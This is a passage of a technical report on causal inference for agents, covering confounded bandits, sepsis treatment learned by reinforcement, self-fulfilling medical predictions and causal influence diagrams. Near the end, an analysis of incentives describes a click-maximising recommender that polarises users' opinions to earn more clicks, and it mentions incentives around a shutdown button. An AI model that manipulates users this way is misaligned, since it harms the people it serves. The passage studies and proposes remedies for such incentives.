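Explanations also helped when the data were completely confounded, by supplying causal information that the recorded choices lacked. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so a model could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Models that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object stood out in all three features, and the same held for colour and texture.

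In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a language-model agent tries alternatives to the expert's recorded actions, observes what each leads to, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. The agent then trains on this material, which includes the outcomes of actions that the expert never took. Its explanations, however, may not match the expert's actual reasons.

An agent may understand a good strategy and still fail to carry it out. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* asked Gemma2 27B to write out a standard algorithm for balancing exploration against reward, calculate the quantities it needed, and then act on them. The study lists failure to act on what they have worked out as one of the models' main failures. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust causal strategies than models that learn only passively. Their tests used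 small causal graphs without loops and a short list of possible experiments, so the results don't show how well passive learning would work in settings as complicated as a hospital.

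## Learning treatment and choice policies from confounded data

When people's reasons for acting are missing from the records, what they were inclined to do can sometimes stand in for those reasons. A simple way to test this idea is with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payout rates and tries to maximize its total payout.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

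*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino with two machines, M1 and M2. Gamblers' choices between the machines depend, without their realising it, on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino knows this, and its machines detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts. The four combinations of drunkenness and blinking in the table are equally likely.

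| Situation | M1 pays | M2 pays | Gambler's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | M1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | M2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | M2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | M1 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, so each machine pays its ordinary customers 15% on average. The law requires at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. Each machine then pays the average of its column, exactly 30%, so the casino passes.

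The two machines pay equally well in both the records and the trial, so an agent that relies on either source has no reason to prefer M1 or M2. But a gambler who notices which machine attracts him and plays the other wins 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% on average.

Bareinboim and colleagues call their rule for finding this strategy the regret decision criterion. If x is the machine the agent is inclined to play, it should play the machine a that maximises

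E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

where Y_{X=a} is the result the agent would get by playing a. The agent conditions on its inclination and treats its final choice as an intervention.

The winning strategy is hidden in each data set but can be computed from the two together. The records show only what happens to people who follow their inclination. The trial would look the same if inclinations made no difference and everyone won 30% of the time. But half the gamblers whom the inspectors sent to M2 were inclined to play it anyway, and the records show that such people win 15% of the time. If q is the winning rate of the other half, then

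30% = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × q

and q is 45%. This calculation assumes that the inspectors recruited from the same crowd that appears in the records. It also needs there to be only two machines, because with three the equation would have two unknown rates. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore suggest stopping people just before they act, noting what they intend to do, and randomising separately within each group.

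The researchers simulated 1,000 rounds of play and measured regret, the winnings an agent loses by not always choosing the best machine. A standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, had an average regret of 150, the same as choosing at random. When the algorithm also took its inclination into account, regret fell to 11. A causal version that started with the 15% figures from the records and used them to guide its early choices reduced regret to 0.9. Most of the improvement came from using the inclination. In another simulated casino, M1 looked better in the records and M2 looked slightly better in the trial, but the best strategy was again to play against one's inclination.

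The inclination plays the same role here as the craving in the tickle defence. EDT and CDT agents that notice it and know the payouts would both play the other machine. But an inclination is informative only if the hidden causes affect whoever has it, so a program watching from another building would have to ask the gambler which machine he was about to play. In a hospital, it could ask the doctor what she intended to prescribe.

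*Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical. It proposes using data on whether patients followed their prescriptions. These data are often available and partly reveal the hidden differences between patients. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the criterion to sequences of decisions with unrecorded confounders.

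### Putting limits on an effect

Without a trial or a record of inclinations, an agent can still calculate upper and lower bounds on an effect. Suppose the first table of drug records in this report had left out how ill the patients were. The agent would know only that 205 of 500 treated patients and 100 of 500 untreated patients died.

To find the death rate if everyone took the drug, the agent needs to know how many of the 500 untreated patients would have died with it. The answer lies between none and all of them, so the rate lies between 20.5% and 70.5%. In general, for a binary outcome,

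P(y, a) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(y, a) + P(not a)

where P(y, a) is the share of all patients who got treatment a and had outcome y. The same reasoning puts the death rate without the drug between 10% and 60%. The drug could therefore prevent up to 39.5 deaths per hundred patients or cause up to 60.5.

These worst-case bounds on the effect always span exactly 100 percentage points and include zero, so an agent can never decide from them whether to treat. They can still save it some experiments. In the casino, the records alone show that neither machine can pay more than 57.5% when chosen at random. An agent looking for the machine with the highest average payout could skip both if it had already found one that paid 60%. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit*, combine such bounds with a bandit algorithm for cases where the effects cannot be identified.

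Sensitivity analysis narrows the bounds by assuming a limit on how strong the confounding could be. Suppose the patients doctors chose to treat were at least as ill as the others. The agent can then assume that, if both groups got the same care, the treated group's death rate would be between 1 and k times the other group's, and calculate the possible effects for different values of k.

| Assumed limit k | Deaths if all took the drug | Deaths if none did | Change in deaths per hundred |
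|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 41% | 20% | +21 |
| 2 | 30.8% to 41% | 20% to 30% | +0.8 to +21 |
| 3 | 27.3% to 41% | 20% to 40% | −12.7 to +21 |

With a limit of 2, the agent would conclude that the drug is harmful, although it actually saves 7.5 lives per hundred. The true ratio is about 2.5 without the drug and 2.9 with it, so only the last row contains the right answer. Once k exceeds 2.05, the ratio of the two raw death rates, confounding could explain all of the apparent harm. The agent can use sensitivity analysis to find how much confounding it would take to overturn a conclusion, but someone who knows how the doctors made their decisions has to judge whether that much is plausible.

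### Can data show which individuals benefit?

A trial measures average effects. A drug that raises survival from 30% to 45% might save 15 patients in a hundred and harm none, or it might save 45 and kill 30. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that combining a trial with observational data can show how many people the drug saves and how many it kills, and that decisions should take both numbers into account.

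For example, suppose that half of patients choose this drug when given the choice. In the records, 90% of those who take it survive, as do 60% of those who refuse it. Patients who choose the drug and survive make up 45% of the population, which equals the trial's survival rate with the drug, so everyone who refuses it would die if given it. Patients who refuse the drug and survive make up 30% of the population, which equals the trial's survival rate without the drug, so everyone who chooses it would die without it. The drug therefore saves 45 of every 100 patients and kills 30.

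Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". They object to basing a decision partly on what would have happened under the treatment a patient did not get, which nobody can observe. They defend standard statistical decision theory, in which only the outcome that actually follows counts.

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds the practical objection that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactuals will in general lead to more deaths. In the example above, suppose a regulator thinks killing a patient with a drug is twice as bad as failing to save one. The 30 patients killed then count for more than the 45 saved, so the regulator bans the drug. Deaths rise to 70 per hundred, from 55 when everyone is treated.

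The regulator could do much better by letting patients choose, since 75% of them would then survive. For this policy, the regulator only needs to take patients' preferences into account, as the gambler did with his inclination, and does not need to count how many patients the drug saves and kills.

Mueller and Pearl used their own example to argue that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), their comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the observational data, and the concern disappears once both analyses use the same information. The rejoinder also proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful.

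The case for combining the two kinds of data therefore seems strong, whichever side is right about counterfactuals. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which is a question of values.

### Learning to treat sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs. When blood pressure falls, doctors give fluids and drugs called vasopressors, adjusting the doses as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have tried to improve these decisions with reinforcement learning.

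In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a system they trained on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and tested on records from many other American hospitals. They grouped patients with similar measurements, divided the doses of fluids and vasopressors into bands, and searched for the doses that led to the best survival in each group. They estimated that the resulting policy would have done better than the doctors. Patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations also died least often.

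Nobody had treated patients according to the policy, so the researchers had to use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from records of people following another one. A common method, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient the weight

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the patient's recorded condition at time t and aₜ is the treatment. The new policy gives that treatment with probability π and the doctors gave it with probability μ. The weighted average outcome is the estimate. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, any patient who got something else at some point has a weight of zero.

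These are essentially the inverse-probability weights from the zidovudine study, and they fail in the same way when the records omit something that influenced the doctors. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the records don't show which patients are severely ill. Half the patients are, and 50% of those die, compared with 10% of the rest. Doctors give a low dose to 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. Patients who got the low dose have a death rate of 18%, compared with 30% overall, so importance sampling would estimate that giving everyone a low dose prevents 12 deaths per hundred patients. The same confounding can produce lower mortality among patients whose doses matched a policy.

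Long sequences of decisions also leave few patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten decisions, only about one patient in a thousand will match it at every step. Omer Gottesman and colleagues, discussing treatments for sepsis and other conditions in 2018, warned that estimates based on so few matches can be very unstable. They also warned that a policy can look better than it is because of how researchers summarise a patient's history, or because of confounding in simple comparisons of matching and non-matching patients. These criticisms leave little reason to trust the size of the AI Clinician's estimated benefit, though they do not show that its advice was bad.

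### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study addressed the single decision of when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, but they agree little on the timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning model on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. The model learned whether to start vasopressin in each hour, up to 120 hours after the shock began. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which often rises in shock.

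The researchers then applied the learned rule to 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have given vasopressin to far more of them than the doctors did, and at lower norepinephrine doses.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours after shock began | 5 | 4 |

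The rule's reward, estimated by importance sampling, was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. In a separate analysis, weighted to adjust for recorded changes in the patients' condition, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). But of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended.

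Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole association if it multiplied or divided the probabilities of both agreement with the rule and death by about 1.46. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, so a confounder of that strength seems quite possible. For the end of the interval closest to no effect, the same formula gives about 1.27.

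In another check, the researchers tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. No such association should exist, and they found none. But severely ill patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones, so a study with serious confounding could also pass this check.

The result also depended on how the data were analyzed. The apparent reduction in mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or discounted later rewards somewhat more. The clinicians' guide *ABC's of AI* calls the benefit "above expectations, warranting caution", because pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest only a small reduction in deaths, if any (risk ratio 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

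Despite such doubts, the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* soon cited the finding among evidence that doctors might start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend. Kalimouttou and colleagues had said that bedside use would first require randomised trials.

A large trial published in October 2026 tested whether starting vasopressin earlier helps patients with septic shock (HealthDay, 2026, *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality*). Hospitals were assigned to recommend vasopressin when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose of other vasopressors reached either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. After 28 days, 31.8% of patients had died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, and the researchers concluded that earlier treatment did not reduce mortality.

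The trial did not test the learned rule, which also accounts for lactate, organ function and time since shock began. The trial's plan, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, also let doctors depart from the recommended threshold. Even among the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ, 68% got vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one. A benefit limited to patients who actually got different treatment would therefore be hard to see in overall death rates.

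Still, patients under the two strategies started vasopressin at median doses of 0.14 and 0.34, a difference at least as large as the one between the learned rule and the doctors. If earlier treatment alone had produced the odds ratio of 0.81, one would expect mortality of about 28.5% under the lower threshold. The trial makes it less likely that earlier treatment alone explains the ratio, though the rule might still help by choosing the right moment for each patient.

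Comparing patients whose treatment did and did not match a rule can still mislead when doctors wrote the rule. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6% among patients treated according to the protocol and 52.6% among the rest. But the first group also included patients who stayed below that dose and got no vasopressin. The reported figures imply that there were about 63 of them among the group's 98 patients, and they were probably less ill to begin with. The difference in mortality persisted after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that it does not establish causation.

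### Accurate predictions that lead to harm

Many medical models only predict what will happen to a patient and leave the treatment decision to a doctor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can harm patients and still appear to work well.

Suppose that half the patients with some cancer have fast-growing tumours, and that all patients have so far had radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 60% die within a year, compared with 40% of the others. Without radiotherapy, the figures would be 80% and 45%. A model trained on the records correctly predicts risks of 60% and 40%. Doctors decide that radiotherapy is futile for anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, so they stop giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours. These patients benefited most from radiotherapy, and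 their death rate rises from 60% to 80%.

A common measure of a model's accuracy is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the change, so the model seems to have improved. A hospital that compared predicted risks with actual death rates would notice that patients with a predicted risk of 60% were now dying at a rate of 80%. But if it just retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 80%, and doctors would feel even more justified in withholding treatment.

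The model's error-free predictions describe how patients fare under the old treatment policy, but the doctors need to know how each patient would fare with and without radiotherapy. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if its predicted risks are correct both before and after doctors start using it. The predictions can stay correct only if the risk in every group stays the same, which means that using the model has not changed the average outcome in any group.

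### Language models as analysts

Language-model agents can now carry out causal analyses. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tested one on synthetic data sets from a 2016 causal-inference competition, for which the true effects are known. Given only a prompt, the model produced answers unrelated to the true effects. With a structured workflow, the same model recovered the true effect in nine of ten randomly selected data sets.

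The effect on treated people is largely identifiable in these data sets. Success on them therefore shows that the agent can estimate an effect when the records contain enough information, but not that it would detect that an important confounder was missing.

The same study used the LaLonde data, a standard test based on a real job-training programme. The agent got only observational data, and the researchers compared its estimate with the $1,794 benefit found in an experiment. Because that figure is widely published, they also had to rule out that the model was reproducing it from its training data.

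*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real data sets and scores identification separately from estimation. This matters because an agent can do the arithmetic correctly after choosing the wrong comparison. In the HIV example, ordinary adjustment for the patients' vitals was calculated competently but gave the wrong comparison.

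## Causal models inside agents and causal diagrams of agents

Two claims about agents and causal models are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. The first is that any agent that copes well enough with changes in its environment must contain a causal model of that environment. The second is that designers should draw a causal diagram of a system and its surroundings before training the system, to see what its objective rewards.

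Researchers state both using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. The remaining nodes, called chance variables, have fixed probabilities given their parents, as in any causal graph. A decision node has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy, and its incoming arrows come from what the agent can observe when it decides. The utility node's incoming arrows come from the variables that utility directly depends on.

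### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt considered how much someone could learn about an environment by watching a good decision-maker respond to changes in it. The changes they allow are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant to it, or turning every "yes" into a "no". A mixture applies one such intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

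If the agent has an optimal policy for every such mixture, then for almost all causal influence diagrams that meet two conditions, these policies determine the causal graph over every variable that influences the utility, and all its probabilities. If the agent's regret can be as high as δ, the policies determine an approximate model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

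One condition is that the decision must not influence any variable that influences the utility. An image classifier meets this condition, because labelling a picture doesn't change what is in it. The HAART problem doesn't, because the first treatment changes the patient's vitals. Most problems in robotics and reinforcement learning don't meet it either. Richens and Everitt used the condition mainly to simplify the proofs and expected to be able to drop it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up on the case they left out. According to its title, robust agents learn causal world models "even under mediation".

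The other condition is that the best policy must depend on how common the various states of the environment are. If a drug helped every patient, a doctor could prescribe it to everyone without knowing anything about disease. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies but never its average. An agent that maximises expected utility may have no reason to respond to such a variable, in which case nothing about the variable can be inferred from the agent's policy.

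### A worked example with two diseases

A small medical case, adapted from one in Richens and Everitt but with invented figures, illustrates the idea of the proof. Patients on a ward may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. The doctor can't tell which, and must decide whether to give everyone a painkiller. Its net benefit is 4 points for a patient with both diseases, 2 for a patient with one, and −2 for a patient with neither, who gets only the side effects. Disease X affects 40% of patients and makes Y more likely. Among patients with X, 90% have Y, compared with 30% of the others. The doctor knows all this. An observer knows the benefits of the drug and sees what the doctor prescribes, but doesn't know the percentages or which disease causes the other.

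If a new treatment prevents X in everyone, 30% of patients will have Y. The painkiller's average benefit is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.8, so the doctor withholds it. This tells the observer only that the benefit is negative. To learn its size, the observer needs a mixture. Let a share q of the patients get the new treatment while the rest somehow acquire both diseases. Nobody would do this to real patients, but the theorem requires an agent that could handle it. The average benefit is now

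−0.8q + 4(1 − q)

which is positive until q reaches 5/6. The doctor therefore stops prescribing when the share passes 83%. An observer who sees the switch can work backwards to the benefit of −0.8, and from there to the 30% of patients who have Y when nobody has X. The table shows the same calculation for four interventions.

| Intervention on a share of patients | Diseases of the remaining patients | Share at which the doctor switches | What the observer infers |
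|---|---|---|---|
| X absent | Both | 83% | 30% have Y |
| X present | Neither | 34% | 90% have Y |
| Y absent | Both | 91% | 40% have X |
| Y present | Neither | 42% | 40% have X |

Changing X changes how common Y is, but changing Y does not affect X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. The three percentages complete the model, and the observer has recovered the relation between two hidden variables from prescriptions alone.

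The observer can infer less precisely from a less careful doctor. If her policy may lose up to 0.2 points per patient, she could switch anywhere between 79% and 87.5% in the first row, and the observer could infer only that 24% to 36% of patients have Y. Halving the permitted loss halves the width of that range, to 27% to 33%, which is the linear relation in the theorem. If X had raised the rate of Y from 30% to only 33%, the ranges for "X absent" and "X present" would overlap, and the observer would have to leave out the arrow from X to Y.

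Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected utility between its two options before the change, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. They calculated what an agent with that much regret might do and did not train one, so the simulation supports the recovery method but isn't evidence that any existing system is robust enough for the method to work on it.

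### Agents that pursue many goals

A later theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states. The agent can observe every state and can reach any state from any other. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in sequence, and the depth n is the largest number of sub-goals. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

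The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 10% at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.11 of the true value. At depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.07 even if the failure rate is 90%. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge of its environment to succeed with any reliability at long sequences of steps. Rare events are an exception. If the transition's probability is 0.01, the error bound for the agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so that agent might know almost nothing about how often the event happens.

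The proof uses either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 100 times. Pressing the left button means it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and pressing the right button means it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A good agent presses the right button when k is well below 30 and the left button when k is well above 30. Someone who offers it this goal for every k can infer the probability from the value of k at which it switches buttons, much as the observer did with the doctor.

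An agent whose goals all concern the next step doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every such goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them.

They also trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n, the rate the theorem predicts for a more reliable agent.

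*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains part of this result by proving a version that limits only the agent's average regret over the bets and allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose one side of a bet would succeed with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w loses a fraction 2w/3 of the best achievable success rate. If that loss is 5%, the agent picks the worse side only 7.5% of the time, so its preferences still show which outcome is more likely. Its choices on nearly even bets reveal little, because picking the worse side barely lowers the success rate.

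Nayebi extends the argument to agents that observe only part of the environment. The transition probabilities may then be unrecoverable, because different hidden processes may look identical to the agent. The agent's memory must still separate histories that require clearly different predictions, if its goals test those predictions.

Nayebi's answer to how causal these world models are depends on the assumption that choosing an action has at least approximately the same effect as setting it from outside. Under that assumption, the agent's policy reveals the effects of interventions on the agent's actions, but it does not in general reveal counterfactuals, such as how many patients a drug saves and how many it kills. A trial has the same limit, as in the earlier example from personalised medicine.

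The policy may not reveal causal relations within a single state either. If a state contains two variables, such as the two diseases, the transition probabilities are generally consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between them. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to handle new environments than new goals in a familiar one.

### Recoverable knowledge and explicit models

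The theorems prove that the agent's policy is, in Richens and Everitt's terms, "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can answer any question they could answer with the model. This is weaker than the phrase "must have learned a causal model" suggests, since the theorems don't prove that the agent consults an internal diagram before acting.

The doctor's example shows how much the two ideas can differ. A machine that stored only the table's four switching points would prescribe perfectly for those mixtures. Nothing in it would represent X as a cause of Y, and it would do no causal reasoning. An observer could still derive the arrow from X to Y from the machine's behaviour, but only if they also knew which variables exist and how the drug's benefits depend on them. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their theorem shows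 that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

Evidence that a system uses an internal model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any it had trained on. This is better evidence that the model uses its representation than behaviour alone could provide, though the game has simple rules. The internal evidence is also ambiguous, because researchers must train a second model to read the activations, and some of the knowledge may be in that second model.

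Some developers avoid the question by building the causal model into the agent. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* proposes a planner that represents a change in its environment as an intervention on an explicit causal model. The planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and which change has taken place, so nobody has to tell it about the change.

The theorems are still informative about systems without such a component. Their contrapositive is that an agent without the relevant causal knowledge will do badly after at least one of the changes, however well it scored before. The theorems do not imply that the agent will encounter that change, and an agent that faces only a narrow range of conditions can do well with much less causal knowledge.

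They also do not favour CDT over EDT, because they concern the policy an agent ends up with and not the rule that produced it. In the example, an EDT doctor who knew that her prescription gave no evidence about her patients' diseases would switch at the same four points as a CDT doctor. This fits the earlier conclusion that an agent can have causal knowledge without following CDT.

### Why records are still not enough

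The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with every change and derives what that agent must know. It doesn't cover how the agent came to know it, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on enough records will acquire a causal model.

Suppose the doctor had only records of which patients had which disease. The records would show that 40% had X, that 54% had Y, and how often the two occurred together, but a graph in which Y causes X would fit them as well as one in which X causes Y. If X causes Y, preventing X lowers the rate of Y to 30%, and the painkiller does harm on average. If Y causes X, preventing X leaves the rate of Y at 54%, and the painkiller's average benefit is 0.54 × 2 + 0.46 × (−2) = +0.16. The doctor therefore can't tell from the records alone which prescription is right once X is prevented.

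Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that even a large neural network cannot use some other regularity to adapt to every change without knowing the arrow, because the arrow could be inferred from the successful policies. If the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions together don't determine the causal graph, no learner can be guaranteed low regret under all the changes. A learner might still guess correctly, or have assumptions that happen to suit its environment, which may be enough for many practical tasks.

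A little data from after an intervention can show whether X causes Y. If a ward's records showed Y falling from 54% to 30% after X was prevented, the doctor would know that X causes Y. Agents that act can also get the missing information by intervening themselves, through experiments. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model that learns passively from others' experiments can learn how to run its own.

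Even the correct causal graph doesn't guarantee fast learning after a change. In 2020 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured that, among models that fit the same data, the one with the correct arrows would adapt fastest when an intervention changed the data. They reasoned that an intervention changes one mechanism, so the causal model has only one part to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by comparing a causal model, with an arrow from cause to effect, and an anticausal model, with the arrow reversed. The cause and the effect could each take 20 values.

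When the intervention changed the cause, the causal model had 20 parameters to adjust and the anticausal model had 420. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the anticausal model's initial squared distance from its new optimum is then at least 20 times the causal model's, and in their experiments it adapted more slowly. But when the intervention set the effect independently of the cause, the causal model had to change its prediction of the effect for each of the cause's 20 values. In one set of 100 simulated cases, the anticausal model adapted faster on average. In another set, generated differently, neither model was consistently faster.

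The causal model was still faster on average in the first set, with both kinds of intervention weighted equally, so the conjecture holds there as a tendency but not in every case. The result doesn't conflict with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because their agent knows which change has occurred, while Le Priol's models had to learn it from new data, one example at a time.

### Finding an incentive in a diagram

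Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at its objective. The paper's main example is a recommender that chooses a series of posts for a user and gets a reward for each click. The designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

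In the diagram, the user's original opinions influence the recommender's model of those opinions, which it observes before choosing. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions influence the clicks. One path therefore runs

posts → later opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in diagrams with one decision, an agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable exactly when a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility. The original opinions aren't on any such path. The recommender would benefit from being able to change them, but its posts come too late to do so. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), explains that such variables are left out because incentives should help to predict behaviour, and an agent can't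 act on a variable it can't influence.

Invented numbers make the definition concrete. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of a balanced series of posts. The same user would click on only 25% of a polarising series if it left his opinions alone, but it makes him more extreme, and he then clicks on 50%. A recommender that maximises clicks chooses the polarising series. To test for an incentive, one asks how many clicks that series would get if the user's opinions were instead those he would have after the balanced one. The answer is 25%. Since this differs from 50%, the effect on opinions matters to the recommender's reward. Formally, an incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

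E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent observes.

Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from later opinions to the reward, which breaks the path. In the example, the reward is now 25% for the polarising series and 30% for the balanced series, so the recommender chooses the balanced one. It still has an incentive to influence the predicted clicks, but it can do so only by finding posts that the user would originally have liked.

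The redesign depends on a causal estimate. In ordinary logs, users saw the polarising posts one after another, and the clicks on those posts came from users whose opinions had already shifted. A prediction model trained on these logs would predict 50% for the polarising posts, and the recommender would polarise users again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

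Removing an incentive also doesn't rule out side effects. If the original user would have clicked on 35% of the polarising posts, the redesigned recommender would choose them, and his opinions would shift as before, even though the recommender would gain nothing from the shift.

Paths into the decision also matter. Suppose a university trains a system to predict applicants' grades, using their high school as an input. An applicant's race influences which high school they attended, and the school influences their grades. Every optimal predictor may then respond to race, even though race isn't an input. Hiding the school from the system removes this response but probably makes the predictions less accurate. Designers of other systems might want such a response, for example to a shutdown button.

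### Which systems count as agents

Incentive analysis starts from a diagram that already marks one node as a decision and another as a utility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often assume these labels, and proposes identifying them by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

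Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. It would also change sides if the ice usually sent it the wrong way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly may stop water as effectively as the mouse finds cheese, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

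To express this in a causal graph, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node for its mechanism, which is the rule that determines the variable from its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule. The mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its reward is where the cheese is likely to be. Arrows from these two mechanisms into the decision rule show that the mouse adapts to changes in them. The experimenter has to distinguish changing where the cheese usually is over many trials, which gives the mouse a chance to adjust, from moving it once after the mouse has settled on a rule. A mouse that goes the wrong way in the second case may still be an agent. Under suitable assumptions, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms turn the results of such experiments into a diagram with the decisions and utilities marked.

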